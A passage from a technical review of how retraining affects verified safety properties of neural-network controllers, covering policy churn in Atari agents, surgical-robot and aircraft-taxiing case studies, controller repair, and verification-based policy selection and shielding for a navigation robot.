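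If there is such a path, the verifier checks whether any real trajectory follows it, which Trainify does not do. The path may be spurious because the environment rules out the sequence of moves, or because the policy chooses a different action in the states it can really reach. If so, the verifier adds conditions that exclude the path and tries again. Since the policy doesn't change between rounds and the number of states is finite, the procedure must eventually find a proof or a real counterexample.

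The 2026 version covers environments that involve chance, such as a robot that sometimes drops a block. It checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a given limit. A single unsafe path may be too unlikely to exceed the limit, so a counterexample is a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. The verifier also has to confirm that all of these paths can start from the same state, since otherwise their probabilities can't be added together.

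Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of policy and task, with networks of two hidden layers and at most 64 neurons per layer. The tasks were stacking blocks, solving a sliding-tile puzzle and delivering packages. The verifier completed its analysis in 16 cases within limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. For one block-stacking policy, the verifier took about two hours to show that the worst-case probability of an unsafe state lies between 0.17 and 0.19. For all four delivery policies, it could establish only that this probability is at least 0.1.

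Checking counterexamples took more than half of the running time in six cases, five of which exceeded the limits. Trainify avoids this work but needs extra training. The method of Vinzent and colleagues also requires variables with finitely many integer values, and they leave continuous variables to future work. It therefore cannot yet verify Trainify's six control tasks, which all have continuous states.

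## Atari agents: how much one training update changes a policy

We can test the claim that further training has unpredictable effects by comparing a policy just before and just after an update. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) did this for agents that play Atari video games in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. A single update typically changed the preferred action in nearly a tenth of the states they sampled, even though it used only a small batch of examples. They named the effect policy churn because most of the change may serve no purpose.

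### Counting changed actions

The two main agents in these experiments, DoubleDQN and R2D2, are value-based, meaning that each has a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each available action. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Churn between two greedy policies is the share of states in which they choose different actions.

For policies that choose actions at random, Schaul and colleagues use a more general form. In each state, they add up the absolute changes in the action probabilities and halve the sum, then average over states. If an update shifts the probabilities of two actions from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%, the change in that state is 0.1.

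They drew the states from the agent's replay buffer, the store of past experience it trains on, so the average covers situations the agent has encountered.

Schaul and colleagues ran DoubleDQN and R2D2 on 15 Atari games with three random seeds per game. DoubleDQN has 1.7 million parameters and trains on batches of 32 transitions. R2D2 has 5.5 million parameters and a memory of earlier observations, uses a different optimiser, and trains on batches of 2,560. On average, one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. In preliminary runs of R2D2 on DM-Lab, a set of 3D environments, the figure was about 20%.

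DoubleDQN performs about ten million updates in a full training run. At a rate of 10% per update, its preferred action in the average state changes a million times. By contrast, a small network that Schaul and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about ten times during training.

In measurements, it takes about one update to change the greedy action in 10% of states, fewer than most specialists expected. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the original DQN algorithm, how many updates this would take, the answers ranged from one to a million, with a median of 1,000.

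Churn was highest early in training, but it continued after performance had stopped changing. By then the agent's play in Pong was arguably optimal, yet an update still changed its action in about 5% of states. R2D2's churn was lower in the last quarter of training than in the first, but DoubleDQN's showed no such drop overall.

For R2D2, the share of states where the policy differed from an earlier one rose quickly and then levelled off, generally at between 20% and 60%. After 100 updates, the policy differed from the earlier one in only slightly more states than after 20, so the changes do not simply add up from one update to the next. Schaul and colleagues note that this would make sense if churn affected only some states.

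### Which explanations survive

Churn does not seem to consist mostly of harmless swaps between equivalent actions. Many actions can be equivalent in a game like Pong, where only moving up, moving down and staying still matter but R2D2 can choose among all 18 Atari actions. However, giving agents the full set of actions in every game barely affected the amount of churn. Schaul and colleagues also tripled the set to 54 actions, so that each action had known duplicates, and the swaps did not concentrate among the duplicates.

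Small differences between action values explain part of the effect. When two actions have nearly equal estimates, a slight error can reverse their order. Advantage Learning, a training method that lowers the estimates of all but the best action, widened these gaps and substantially reduced churn but did not eliminate it.

Schaul and colleagues also tested whether churn comes from changing data, since an agent that changes its policy also changes the experience it learns from. They trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames, froze a copy of the policy, and let only the frozen copy play. The other copy kept training on the resulting data, and its churn stayed high. Churn also stayed high when they replaced the training targets, which normally shift with the network's estimates, with the frozen policy's actual returns.

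This setup resembles fine-tuning a finished policy, since a competent agent trains further on examples of its own good play. In earlier experiments of this kind, the agent could still become unstable and lose its ability to play. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn is part of the reason.

Only freezing every layer except the last had a large effect in these tests. The output then depended linearly on the weights still in training, and churn dropped dramatically. Much of the churn returned when two or more layers were trained.

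They conclude that churn probably requires both a nonlinear network in which any update can affect all states and a noisy training process. Noise can come from small batches, high learning rates or unreliable targets. The layer-freezing test directly supports the first condition, but the evidence for the second is less direct. In Catch, a toy game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, gradually lowering the learning rate reduced churn after the agent had mastered the game. R2D2, whose batches are 80 times as large, had less churn than DoubleDQN, but the two agents differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to batch size.

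### How a small batch changes distant states

The mechanism is easiest to see in a formula that Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, use to analyse churn. Suppose an update trains a network f on one state s. For a small update, the output at another state s′ changes by approximately

learning rate × k(s′, s) × error at s,

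where the error is the amount by which the target exceeds the output. The factor k, called the neural tangent kernel, is the dot product of two gradients:

k(s′, s) = ∇f(s′) · ∇f(s).

Each gradient lists how strongly every weight influences the output at that state. k is the sum, over all weights, of the product of each weight's influences at s and s′. If the same weights strongly influence the output at both states, k is usually far from zero, and training on s also changes the output at s′. In a lookup table, k is zero for any two different states.

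The formula gives the correct side effect for the network with two hidden neurons, which was trained at x = 1 to output 1.2 instead of 1. For the trained parameters w1, w2 and b, the gradient is (1, 0, 1) at x = 1 and (0, 1, 1) at x = −1. Their dot product is 1, all of it from the shared bias. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an error of 0.2, the formula gives a change of 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1 at x = −1, which is the change that broke the proved property. At x = 1, k is 2, so the change is the intended 0.2.

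The formula is exact here because only the output layer changed. In a deep network, the hidden layers change too, so the gradients shift during an update. A batch also contains many examples, and their effects on a distant state may add up or cancel.

In a value-based agent, a tiny change in the outputs can reverse a decision. Suppose its value estimates in some distant state are 5.00 for left and 4.98 for right. An update that raises the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.04 makes right the preferred action, although both estimates change by less than 1%.

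### From changed actions to broken properties

A changed action is not always unsafe. The controls may have no effect while a character is falling, and going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up. In Catch, Schaul and colleagues could calculate where the choice of action affected the score. Well after the agent had mastered the game, most of the changes occurred in states where the choice made no difference, and the critical actions changed less and less often.

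This is encouraging for properties that the reward already enforces. But a property may forbid behavior that the reward doesn't penalize. If two routes to a goal are equally good and only one crosses a forbidden area, switching to that route violates the property without changing the score.

The average also gives little information about whether an update will affect a particular property. Suppose 5% of actions change per update and a property covers 20 states. If the changes were independent and equally likely in every state, all 20 actions would stay the same with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. But actual changes are concentrated in certain states, so the probability for a given property could be close to 0 or close to 1.

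Rare states make this problem worse because a safety property often concerns situations that a competent agent seldom enters, such as being about to collide, and the replay buffer may contain few or no examples of them. Churn could be zero in every sampled state even though the policy fails in an unsampled one. Schaul and colleagues found that side effects are common, but they did not check formal properties, so their results don't show how often those side effects would invalidate a proof.

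### Policy-gradient methods and continuous control

In a preliminary test on some of the Atari games, Schaul and colleagues found that IMPALA, which combines a directly trained policy with value estimates, had churn comparable to that of the value-based agents. They tested it because policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly and so might change more smoothly than value-based agents, whose choice switches abruptly when two estimates change order. IMPALA's churn fell to zero by the end of training, but only because the learning rate did too.

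PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, limits large policy changes by comparing an action's probability with its probability under the policy that collected the data. It discourages updates that push the ratio of the two outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Tang and Berseth point out that this protects only the states in the current batch. Suppose the ratio for one state is 1.15 after an update. If the next update uses a batch without that state but still raises the action's probability there by 10% through shared weights, the ratio becomes 1.265. Tang and Berseth measured clear churn in PPO on simulated robots, and infer that the ratio is likely to leave the range in this way.

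They also found churn in TD3 and SAC, two continuous-control methods, though less than in DoubleDQN relative to the scale of the outputs. They suggest the churn is smaller because TD3 and SAC use separate networks for the policy and the value estimates, and perhaps because the robots' dynamics are smoother than the games'.

A more recent measurement suggests that churn can decline considerably as an agent improves. Park (2026), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, trained PQN, a newer value-based method, on ten Atari games with three seeds each and tracked the share of states in which the chosen action changed. The share started high and fell steadily. Each comparison spans a round of training on newly collected data, so the percentages are not comparable with those for single updates. Park uses the measure to enlarge the batches as the policy stabilizes. For PPO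 on continuous tasks, where requiring identical actions is too strict, Park instead uses the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

Other researchers measure the effect of an update on performance instead of on individual actions. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, found that popular algorithms for continuous control often reach policies from which a single update can lead to a wide range of returns. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured this spread for PPO on four simulated walking and running robots. They started from one policy, updated it separately on many batches, and recorded the return of each resulting policy. The table gives the standard deviation of these returns, averaged over ten training seeds, for PPO and two modified versions.

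| Robot | PPO | Rejecting risky updates | Penalising extreme predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The first modification, from Rahn and colleagues, tries out updates and rejects those that too often lead to very low returns. The second trains a network to predict the whole distribution of future returns and penalises the policy when that distribution has heavy tails. It reduced the spread by about 75% on Walker2D but increased it on HalfCheetah, where ordinary PPO was the most stable.

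The training method also affects how much change a finished policy can tolerate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how large random changes to a trained policy's weights had to be before the policy failed at its task. On small control and grid tasks, policies trained with evolution strategies, which search by trying random variations of the weights, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the criterion for failure. A training update follows a gradient instead of a random direction, so it may have a different effect.

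### Reducing churn

Tang and Berseth propose a simple way to reduce churn, called CHAIN. At each update, the program draws a second batch of states alongside the training batch and adds a penalty for changing the network's outputs there. For a value network Q, the quantity to minimise is

training loss + λ × average of (Q_now − Q_previous)² over the second batch,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally the penalty would compare the outputs before and after the coming update, but the new weights do not exist yet, so CHAIN compares the current network with the one from the previous update.

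CHAIN reduced churn in DoubleDQN, PPO, TD3 and SAC and often increased reward. The gains were large for big networks. On the Ant robot, a PPO network four times the usual width reached an average return of 3,014 without CHAIN and 4,917 with it. The best value of λ, which sets CHAIN's strength, varies widely between tasks. For PPO, it was 50 on HalfCheetah and between 1,000 and 10,000 on Ant. Tang and Berseth therefore added a rule that adjusts λ automatically, but the rule also needs different settings for different groups of tasks.

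A simpler way to reduce the side effect is to lower the learning rate, since the two are proportional in the formula above. But this also slows the intended learning. When Tang and Berseth halved TD3's learning rate on the Walker2d robot, the final return fell from 4,059 to 2,775, and at a tenth of the usual rate it fell to 1,314. DoubleDQN, however, scored higher on two small games at half the usual rate. All these agents learned from scratch, and someone who needs only a small correction to a finished policy may be able to accept slower learning.

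Suppressing churn completely during training could also hurt learning, because agents need to try different actions and churn helps them do so. DoubleDQN usually explores by acting at random 1% of the time, but in many games Schaul and colleagues could remove this randomness with little loss because churn provided enough variety. When they removed both the randomness and the churn, performance collapsed in most games. However, most of the benefit of churn remained when the acting policy changed only once every 1,000 updates, so agents seem to need far less churn than they have. A finished policy no longer has to explore, so it doesn't benefit from churn.

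CHAIN's main limitation for verification is that it penalises an average over sampled states. It makes large side effects less likely, but the designer still has to verify the updated network.

Repeated retraining may make side effects worse. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, studied agents that learn a sequence of tasks and gradually lose their ability to learn new ones. Churn grew as this ability declined. They attribute the growth to a fall in the rank of the matrix of kernel values k for all pairs of states. As the rank falls, the gradients at different states become less independent, so it becomes harder to change the output in one state without changing it in others. A version of CHAIN for continual learning helped prevent this and improved performance on several sets of tasks.

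## A surgical robot and a taxiing aircraft: training against some failures and not others

None of the churn measurements included a formal property. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained policies for a simulated surgical robot against different groups of safety properties, then checked every policy against all of them. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) retrained the network that steers a taxiing aircraft to remove particular failures. In both studies, some failures that the training did not target remained and others got worse.

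### Lifting tissue inside a safe workspace

To remove a kidney tumour through small incisions, a surgeon must first lift away the fat that covers it. This step, called tissue retraction, demands much of the surgeon's attention, so Pore and colleagues tried to automate it for one arm of the da Vinci surgical robot, entirely in simulation. In the approach phase, the open gripper moves towards the tumour. In the retract phase, the gripper holds the fat and pulls it to a target position.

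The policy observes whether the gripper is open, the positions of its tip and the current target, and the distance between them. Along each of three axes, it can move the tip half a millimetre forwards or backwards or leave it in place. The reward rises as the tip gets closer to the target. If the tip leaves a safe workspace or the arm touches an organ, the program subtracts a penalty of 1, which is large because the reward otherwise stays between −1 and 0.

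Eleven properties describe the limits of the workspace. Each phase has a lower and an upper limit along each axis, except that the approach phase has no upper limit on the y axis, where nothing is in the way. Each property concerns a single decision and requires one action to score lower than another. The policy doesn't always take the action with the highest score, so it can occasionally take an unsafe step even when the property has been proved.

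### Comparing two actions over a range of inputs

Bounds on the outputs often cannot settle such a comparison, even when they are exact. Suppose there is one input x between 0 and 1, and two actions with the scores

A = x, B = x + 0.3.

B is always higher than A. But A ranges from 0 to 1 and B from 0.3 to 1.3, and because these ranges overlap, the bounds don't rule out that A is sometimes higher. A verifier can rule this out by splitting the input into quarters. In the first quarter, A is at most 0.25 and B is at least 0.3, and in each of the other three, A's maximum is also below B's minimum. A verifier could also avoid the split by bounding the difference B − A, which is always 0.3.

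Splitting also shows where a property fails. Suppose a third action, C, always scores 0.6, and A must stay below it. The property holds in the first two quarters and fails throughout the last. In the third quarter, from 0.5 to 0.75, it holds in part and fails in the rest, so the verifier halves that quarter. The part above 0.625 fails, and the part below is still undecided. The splits so far show that the property fails on between 37.5% and 50% of the range. Further splits bring both bounds closer to the true value of 40%.

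This share of the input region is called the violation rate. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) introduced it in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* because policies with similar rewards can differ greatly in safety, and a verifier's yes or no doesn't rank them. To save time, they estimated output bounds from sampled points. In one test, where an output's true range was 0.0091, the formal tool Neurify gave a range of 11 and 20 samples gave 0.0063. Sampling avoids Neurify's overestimate but can miss violations because it can underestimate the range. Pore and colleagues propagated formal bounds instead.

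Finding an exact rate often takes too much computation, so *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a randomised estimate with a provable bound on its error. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) describes a sampled version fast enough to use as a penalty during training.

Pore and colleagues call the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of a violation, which is wrong in general because the rate treats all inputs in the box as equally likely. If a property fails on 3% of the box but the robot spends half its time in that part, it will violate the property far more than 3% of the time. Corsi and colleagues had already warned that the rate does not measure the true probability in operation. The rate can also overstate the risk. In 1,000 simulated episodes, the robot trained against all the properties rarely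 entered states where it would violate one.

### Eleven properties and six policies

Pore and colleagues trained all the policies with PPO. One had no safety penalty, another had a penalty for every property, and three more, labelled groups A, B and C here, had penalties for only some of the properties. They also verified the fully penalised policy after 400 of its roughly 800 training epochs. The table gives the violation rates in per cent, and a dagger marks the properties that each group's penalty covered.

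| Limit | No penalty | All | All, halfway | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower x | 91.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 0.0† | 14.0 | 86.7 |
| Approach, upper x | 7.6 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 0.0† | 51.2 | 7.0 |
| Approach, lower y | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0† | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Approach, lower z | 61.5 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.3† | 40.0 |
| Approach, upper z | 29.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0† | 32.3 |
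| Retract, lower x | 11.3 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 100.0 | 1.6† |
| Retract, upper x | 20.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0† | 0.0 |
| Retract, lower y | 75.0 | 0.0 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0† |
| Retract, upper y | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 0.0† |
| Retract, lower z | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 0.0† |
| Retract, upper z | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0† |
| Average | 27.0 | 3.1 | 39.3 | 14.5 | 19.7 | 15.2 |

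Penalising every property cut the average violation rate from 27% to about 3% and barely affected performance on the task. The robot exposed 41% of the tumour's surface with the penalties and 42% without them. Most of the remaining violations concern the lower x limit in the approach phase, where the spinal column is in the way.

Pore and colleagues report that the partly penalised policies never violated the properties in their own penalties, but their figures include two exceptions, 14.3% for group B and 1.6% for group C. The other nine rates are zero. Violation rates are much higher for the properties left out of a policy's penalty. The group A policy violates the upper z limit in the approach phase on 100% of the tested region, and the group B policy does the same for the lower x limit in the retract phase.

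The three policies trained with penalties have 22 violation rates for properties their penalties didn't cover. Ten of these rates are lower than those of the policy trained without a penalty, six are the same and six are higher. They average 24%, compared with 27% on the same properties for the policy without a penalty. Penalizing some violations therefore didn't make the others more frequent on average, but five of the six increases are large, such as the rise from 0% to 49.2% in group A. Pore and colleagues suggest that a policy may compensate for one restriction by moving unsafely in another direction, but say this needs further study.

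The results show that a policy can satisfy the properties it trained against and still fail others completely. They don't show that a fix can break a property that held before, because each policy was trained from scratch rather than by fixing another. With only one figure per policy and property, the differences may also partly reflect chance.

The halfway measurement comes closer to this question, because it compares an earlier and a later version of the same policy. Most rates fell sharply over the second half of training. But the rate for the lower z limit in the approach phase rose from 0% to 9.4%, although the penalty covered that limit throughout, so further training broke a property that the policy had satisfied. That training lasted some 800,000 steps, however, and was not a small correction to a finished policy.

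### Finding the failures of a taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A handwritten controller turns these two estimates into a steering command. The network learned from labelled images through supervised learning, not reinforcement learning.

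Fremont and colleagues tested the network with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for failures by running simulations. This method, called falsification, can find failures but can't prove that the network has none.

Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many of the tests began up to 8 metres away, so Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there until the 30-second run ended. They varied the starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement in 55% and left the runway in 9%.

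Plotting the results against each condition revealed several separate problems. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It veered off completely between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, because another runway crosses there and interrupts the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

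They also replaced the network's estimates with the true values and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft then always met the requirement, so the errors came from the network, not the controller.

### Retraining the aircraft's network

Fremont and colleagues trained the first new version on fresh images drawn at random from all the test conditions, keeping the training set the same size. For another version, they used Halton sampling to spread the conditions more evenly. The failures that depended on the time of day and the clouds went away, but the aircraft still had trouble at the intersection.

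They then built a training set weighted towards the intersection. The 400 metres around it supplied 50% of the images, up from 20%. The first 400 metres of the runway, another weak spot, supplied 35%. The other 1,200 metres supplied 15%, down from 60%.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
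| Weighted towards the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

The weighted set gave the best overall result. The aircraft now rarely left the runway near the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Elsewhere on the runway, this version did worse than the other two retrained versions. Fremont and colleagues suggest that a larger training set might be necessary, which makes sense because the extra images of the intersection had replaced others.

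All of these networks were new, but in a further experiment Fremont and colleagues kept training the network that had reached 82%. They kept its old images and added 20% more, trying three kinds separately. Success rose to 85% with extra images from random conditions, stayed at 82% with images from conditions in which the network often failed, and fell to 73% with images of the intersection alone.

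This experiment is closer to a real fix because it changes an existing network to remove a known fault. All the old images stayed in the training set, so missing examples of other conditions can't explain the drop. Chance may still explain some of it, since the results appear to come from one training run of each kind.

### What a check of the targeted failures would miss

For the surgical robot, the verifier checked all eleven properties on every policy. If it had checked only the three in group A's penalty, the policy trained with that penalty would have shown 0% violations on each. The results would not have shown that the policy's preferred actions break the upper z limit everywhere in the tested region.

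The aircraft had only one requirement, so the question is under which conditions it held. Tests at the intersection alone, or the overall success rate, would have made the weighted network look like a pure improvement. The loss was visible only in the results broken down by position. If success had risen by 27 percentage points on the fifth of the runway around the intersection and fallen by 3 points everywhere else, the overall rate would have risen by 3 points, the difference between 83% and 86%.

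### Measurements before and after a fix

Later studies compare the same controller before and after a change. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) returned to TaxiNet and estimated the set of starting states from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway. They added images from this set to the original training data and trained the existing network further. The unsafe set shrank by 20%. On a runway at another airport, however, the new controller did worse than the old one in part of the state space. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during further training. They estimated the unsafe sets with a neural network, so these results are not proofs either.

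The same tradeoff appears in image classifiers. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 ways of correcting a trained network and counted the new errors on images the network had previously classified correctly. Methods that changed the network more tended to correct more errors but also cause more new ones. Editable Training, for example, corrected 36% of the errors but introduced new ones at a rate of 12%. GenMuNN caused almost no new errors but corrected hardly any old ones.

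A much larger loss occurred in simulated city driving. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) started with a policy that was safe in 1,464 of 1,708 test scenarios. They fine-tuned the whole network with reinforcement learning, using only training scenarios in which the policy had driven unsafely. This repaired 111 of the 244 unsafe test scenarios, but only 871 of the safe ones stayed safe, so the total number of safe scenarios fell from 1,464 to 982. The fine-tuned policy was a baseline for Guan and Li's own method, so they had little reason to tune it well, and training only on failures makes forgetting more likely.

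The clearest evidence about proved properties comes from Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*. They divided the starting states of two systems, an underwater vehicle and the mountain car, into small regions and ran a formal verifier on each region before and after a repair. The repair made random changes to the network's weights and favoured changes that helped in the failing regions.

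| | Underwater vehicle | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Regions proved before the repair | 141 | 366 |
| Of these, no longer proved afterwards | 9 | 29 |
| Regions with known failures before | 896 | 523 |
| Of these, no failures found afterwards | 730 | 189 |

For the underwater vehicle, all nine lost proofs may be false alarms, because simulation found no failures in regions that previously had none. For the mountain car, the counts imply real damage. The repair should have reduced the number of failing regions from 523 to 334, but there were 363 afterwards, so 29 regions had started to fail. Before the repair, only 11 regions were neither proved correct nor known to fail, so at least 18 of the 29 must be regions where the verifier had proved the old controller correct.

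Lu and colleagues also tried repairing the controllers by following the gradient, rejecting any step that made a protected starting state fail. This method found no acceptable change at any of the three step sizes they tried. Random changes with a safeguard for the proved regions worked better, and kept every proof on both the underwater vehicle and the mountain car. They repaired the same 730 regions on the underwater vehicle, but only 123 instead of 189 on the mountain car. The safeguard didn't cover the 11 unsettled regions, and judging by the counts, 10 of them began to fail.

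## Robot navigation: using verification to choose or shield policies without retraining them

All the repairs described so far changed the network. A designer can also keep the weights unchanged, either by training many policies and using a verifier to choose among them, or by adding a component that corrects a policy's actions while the robot runs. Both approaches use verification results directly, which Zhang's group had said designers seldom do.

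### A pool of 780 policies

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained and verified a pool of policies for the Turtlebot 3, a wheeled research robot less than 20 centimetres long, wide and tall. The robot has to reach a target without a map. The policy's nine inputs are the target's distance and direction and the readings from seven lidar beams, which are spaced 30° apart across the half-circle in front of the robot and measure the distance to obstacles up to one metre away. The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and chooses whether the robot moves forward 5 centimetres, turns left 30° or turns right 30°.

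The reward at each step is three times the decrease in the robot's distance to the target, minus 0.001 to discourage taking extra steps. Reaching the target adds 1 and a collision subtracts 1.

Amir and colleagues trained policies with DDQN (called DoubleDQN in the Atari experiments), PPO, and Reinforce, a basic policy-gradient method. They ran each algorithm with 52 random seeds and saved five versions of the policy from each run at different points in training, for a total of 260 policies per algorithm. They kept only policies that had reached the target in at least 96% of training episodes, so success rate was no reason to prefer one over another.

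### Turning collisions and loops into queries

Three of the six properties concern a collision caused by a single decision. In one, the precondition places an obstacle between 13.5 and 18.5 centimetres straight ahead, while the other six beams measure at least 20 centimetres of free space, enough to turn. The target may lie in any direction. The verifier searches for such readings for which the policy chooses to move forward. Moving forward leaves the robot too close to the obstacle to rotate, so it collides within two steps. The other two properties place the obstacle on the beam 30° to the left or right of centre.

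The remaining properties concern loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever. In a query about a loop, the readings at successive steps must be consistent with each other. Amir and colleagues made this easy by setting the angle between beams equal to the turning angle. If the readings from left to right are l1, l2, …, l7 and the robot turns right, the next readings are l2, …, l8, where only l8 is new. Turning back left restores the original readings.

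Checking for an alternating loop therefore takes only two copies of the network. The verifier looks for readings at which the policy turns right and then, after the shift, turns left. Since the policy is deterministic, the robot would repeat these two moves forever. A full rotation takes twelve turns of 30°, so that query needs twelve copies that all output the same turn, with 384 ReLUs in total compared with 32 in a single copy. The encoding doesn't cover loops in which the robot also moves forward, because the readings then change in ways that depend on the unknown surroundings.

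The verifier was Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, with a limit of 12 hours per query. Collision queries usually took seconds, alternating loops took minutes and full rotations took a few hours. Of the 4,680 queries, 9.6% timed out, all of them on full rotations. About 29% of all full-rotation queries timed out, as did just over half of the full-rotation queries for DDQN.

### Two policies without a violation

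The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 policies violated each property, with the number of unsettled queries in brackets.

| Property violated | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision on the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision on the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| Endless left rotation | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
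| Endless right rotation | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two that violated none were both trained with PPO. However, PPO policies got into alternating loops more often than Reinforce policies did. Of the 125 endless rotations by Reinforce policies, 120 went to the right.

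Amir and colleagues also searched for collisions with a gradient attack, which starts from one input and repeatedly adjusts it to make the forbidden action score higher. The attack found 1,421 of the 2,126 violations that the verifier found, so someone who used it to select policies would have kept many that fail. Each attack started only from the middle of the region, and a more thorough attack would probably have found more violations.

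To measure how cautious the policies were, they then used a binary search to find the shortest distance to an obstacle ahead at which a policy would still move forward with the other beams clear. This distance was just over 42 centimetres for one of the two surviving policies and 88 centimetres for the other. A robot that cautious takes longer routes and may never reach a target near an obstacle.

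When Amir and colleagues ran the rejected policies on a physical Turtlebot, the robot did collide and get stuck in loops, which confirms that the violations the verifier found were not just false alarms. They give no failure rates.

Passing also did not rule out every violation, because the verifier counted one only if the forbidden action outscored the alternatives by a set margin. For PPO's collision queries the margin was 4.821, which is larger than the gap between the best and second-best action in 75% of the decisions sampled from ordinary runs. Amir and colleagues chose the margins this way to compare algorithms whose outputs have different scales. But the robot moves forward whenever that action scores highest, so the two policies that passed may still drive into an obstacle in states where moving forward scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. To select a policy for real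 use, a designer would have to repeat the queries with no margin, and perhaps none of the 780 would pass.

### Another seed, or more training

A designer whose policy fails could train another from a new seed. The two surviving policies came from at most two of PPO's 52 seeds, so a new PPO run would produce a policy that passes about once in 26 attempts at best. None of the 104 runs with the other two algorithms produced one. Two successes are too few for a precise estimate, but a new seed is more likely to produce a policy with different violations than one with none.

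The three collision properties tended to hold or fail together. Each held for between 20% and 25% of the PPO policies. If they were independent, about three policies would have satisfied all of them, but 24 did. Some training runs evidently produce policies that are better at avoiding collisions in general.

A network can also lose a property when it is trained for longer. Amir and colleagues looked for runs in which an earlier version provably avoided endless rotations in one direction and a later version did not. They found 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO. This supports Zhang's concern more directly than the churn measurements do, because a verifier checked both versions, although the extra training was not an attempt to fix anything. There may be more cases among the unsettled queries, especially for DDQN. PPO's low count fits its limit on policy changes, but PPO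 policies also violated the two rotation properties least often, so they had fewer chances to lose them.

The latest version of a policy is therefore not always the best one to keep. Saving several versions takes no extra training and leaves more policies to choose from after verification.

### Shielding only where the policy may fail

Selection adds no computation while the robot runs, but it doesn't help if every policy in the pool fails. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 PPO policies for each of two navigation tasks, varying only the seed, and found none that was safe for all inputs. The five best policies for Particle World, a simple two-dimensional task, had no collisions in 100 trials, but for each one the verifier found states in which it would hit a wall.

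Shielding uses a separate component to check every action the policy proposes and replace any that breaks a rule. In Particle World, the rule is that the agent must not move further in any direction than the distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction. Running the shield at every step multiplied computing time by 31 to 40, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. The increase was so large partly because the policy is a tiny network, while the shield has to evaluate 1,000 logical formulas.

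Verification can show in advance where the shield is unnecessary. The sampling tool ε-ProVe divides the input space into boxes and labels each one safe or unsafe. Marabou then checks the boxes labelled safe and relabels as unsafe any that contain a counterexample. In Particle World, this left about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average, too many to search quickly at every step, so a clustering algorithm merged them into fewer, larger ones. While the agent runs, the program calls the shield only when the current state lies in one of the merged boxes.

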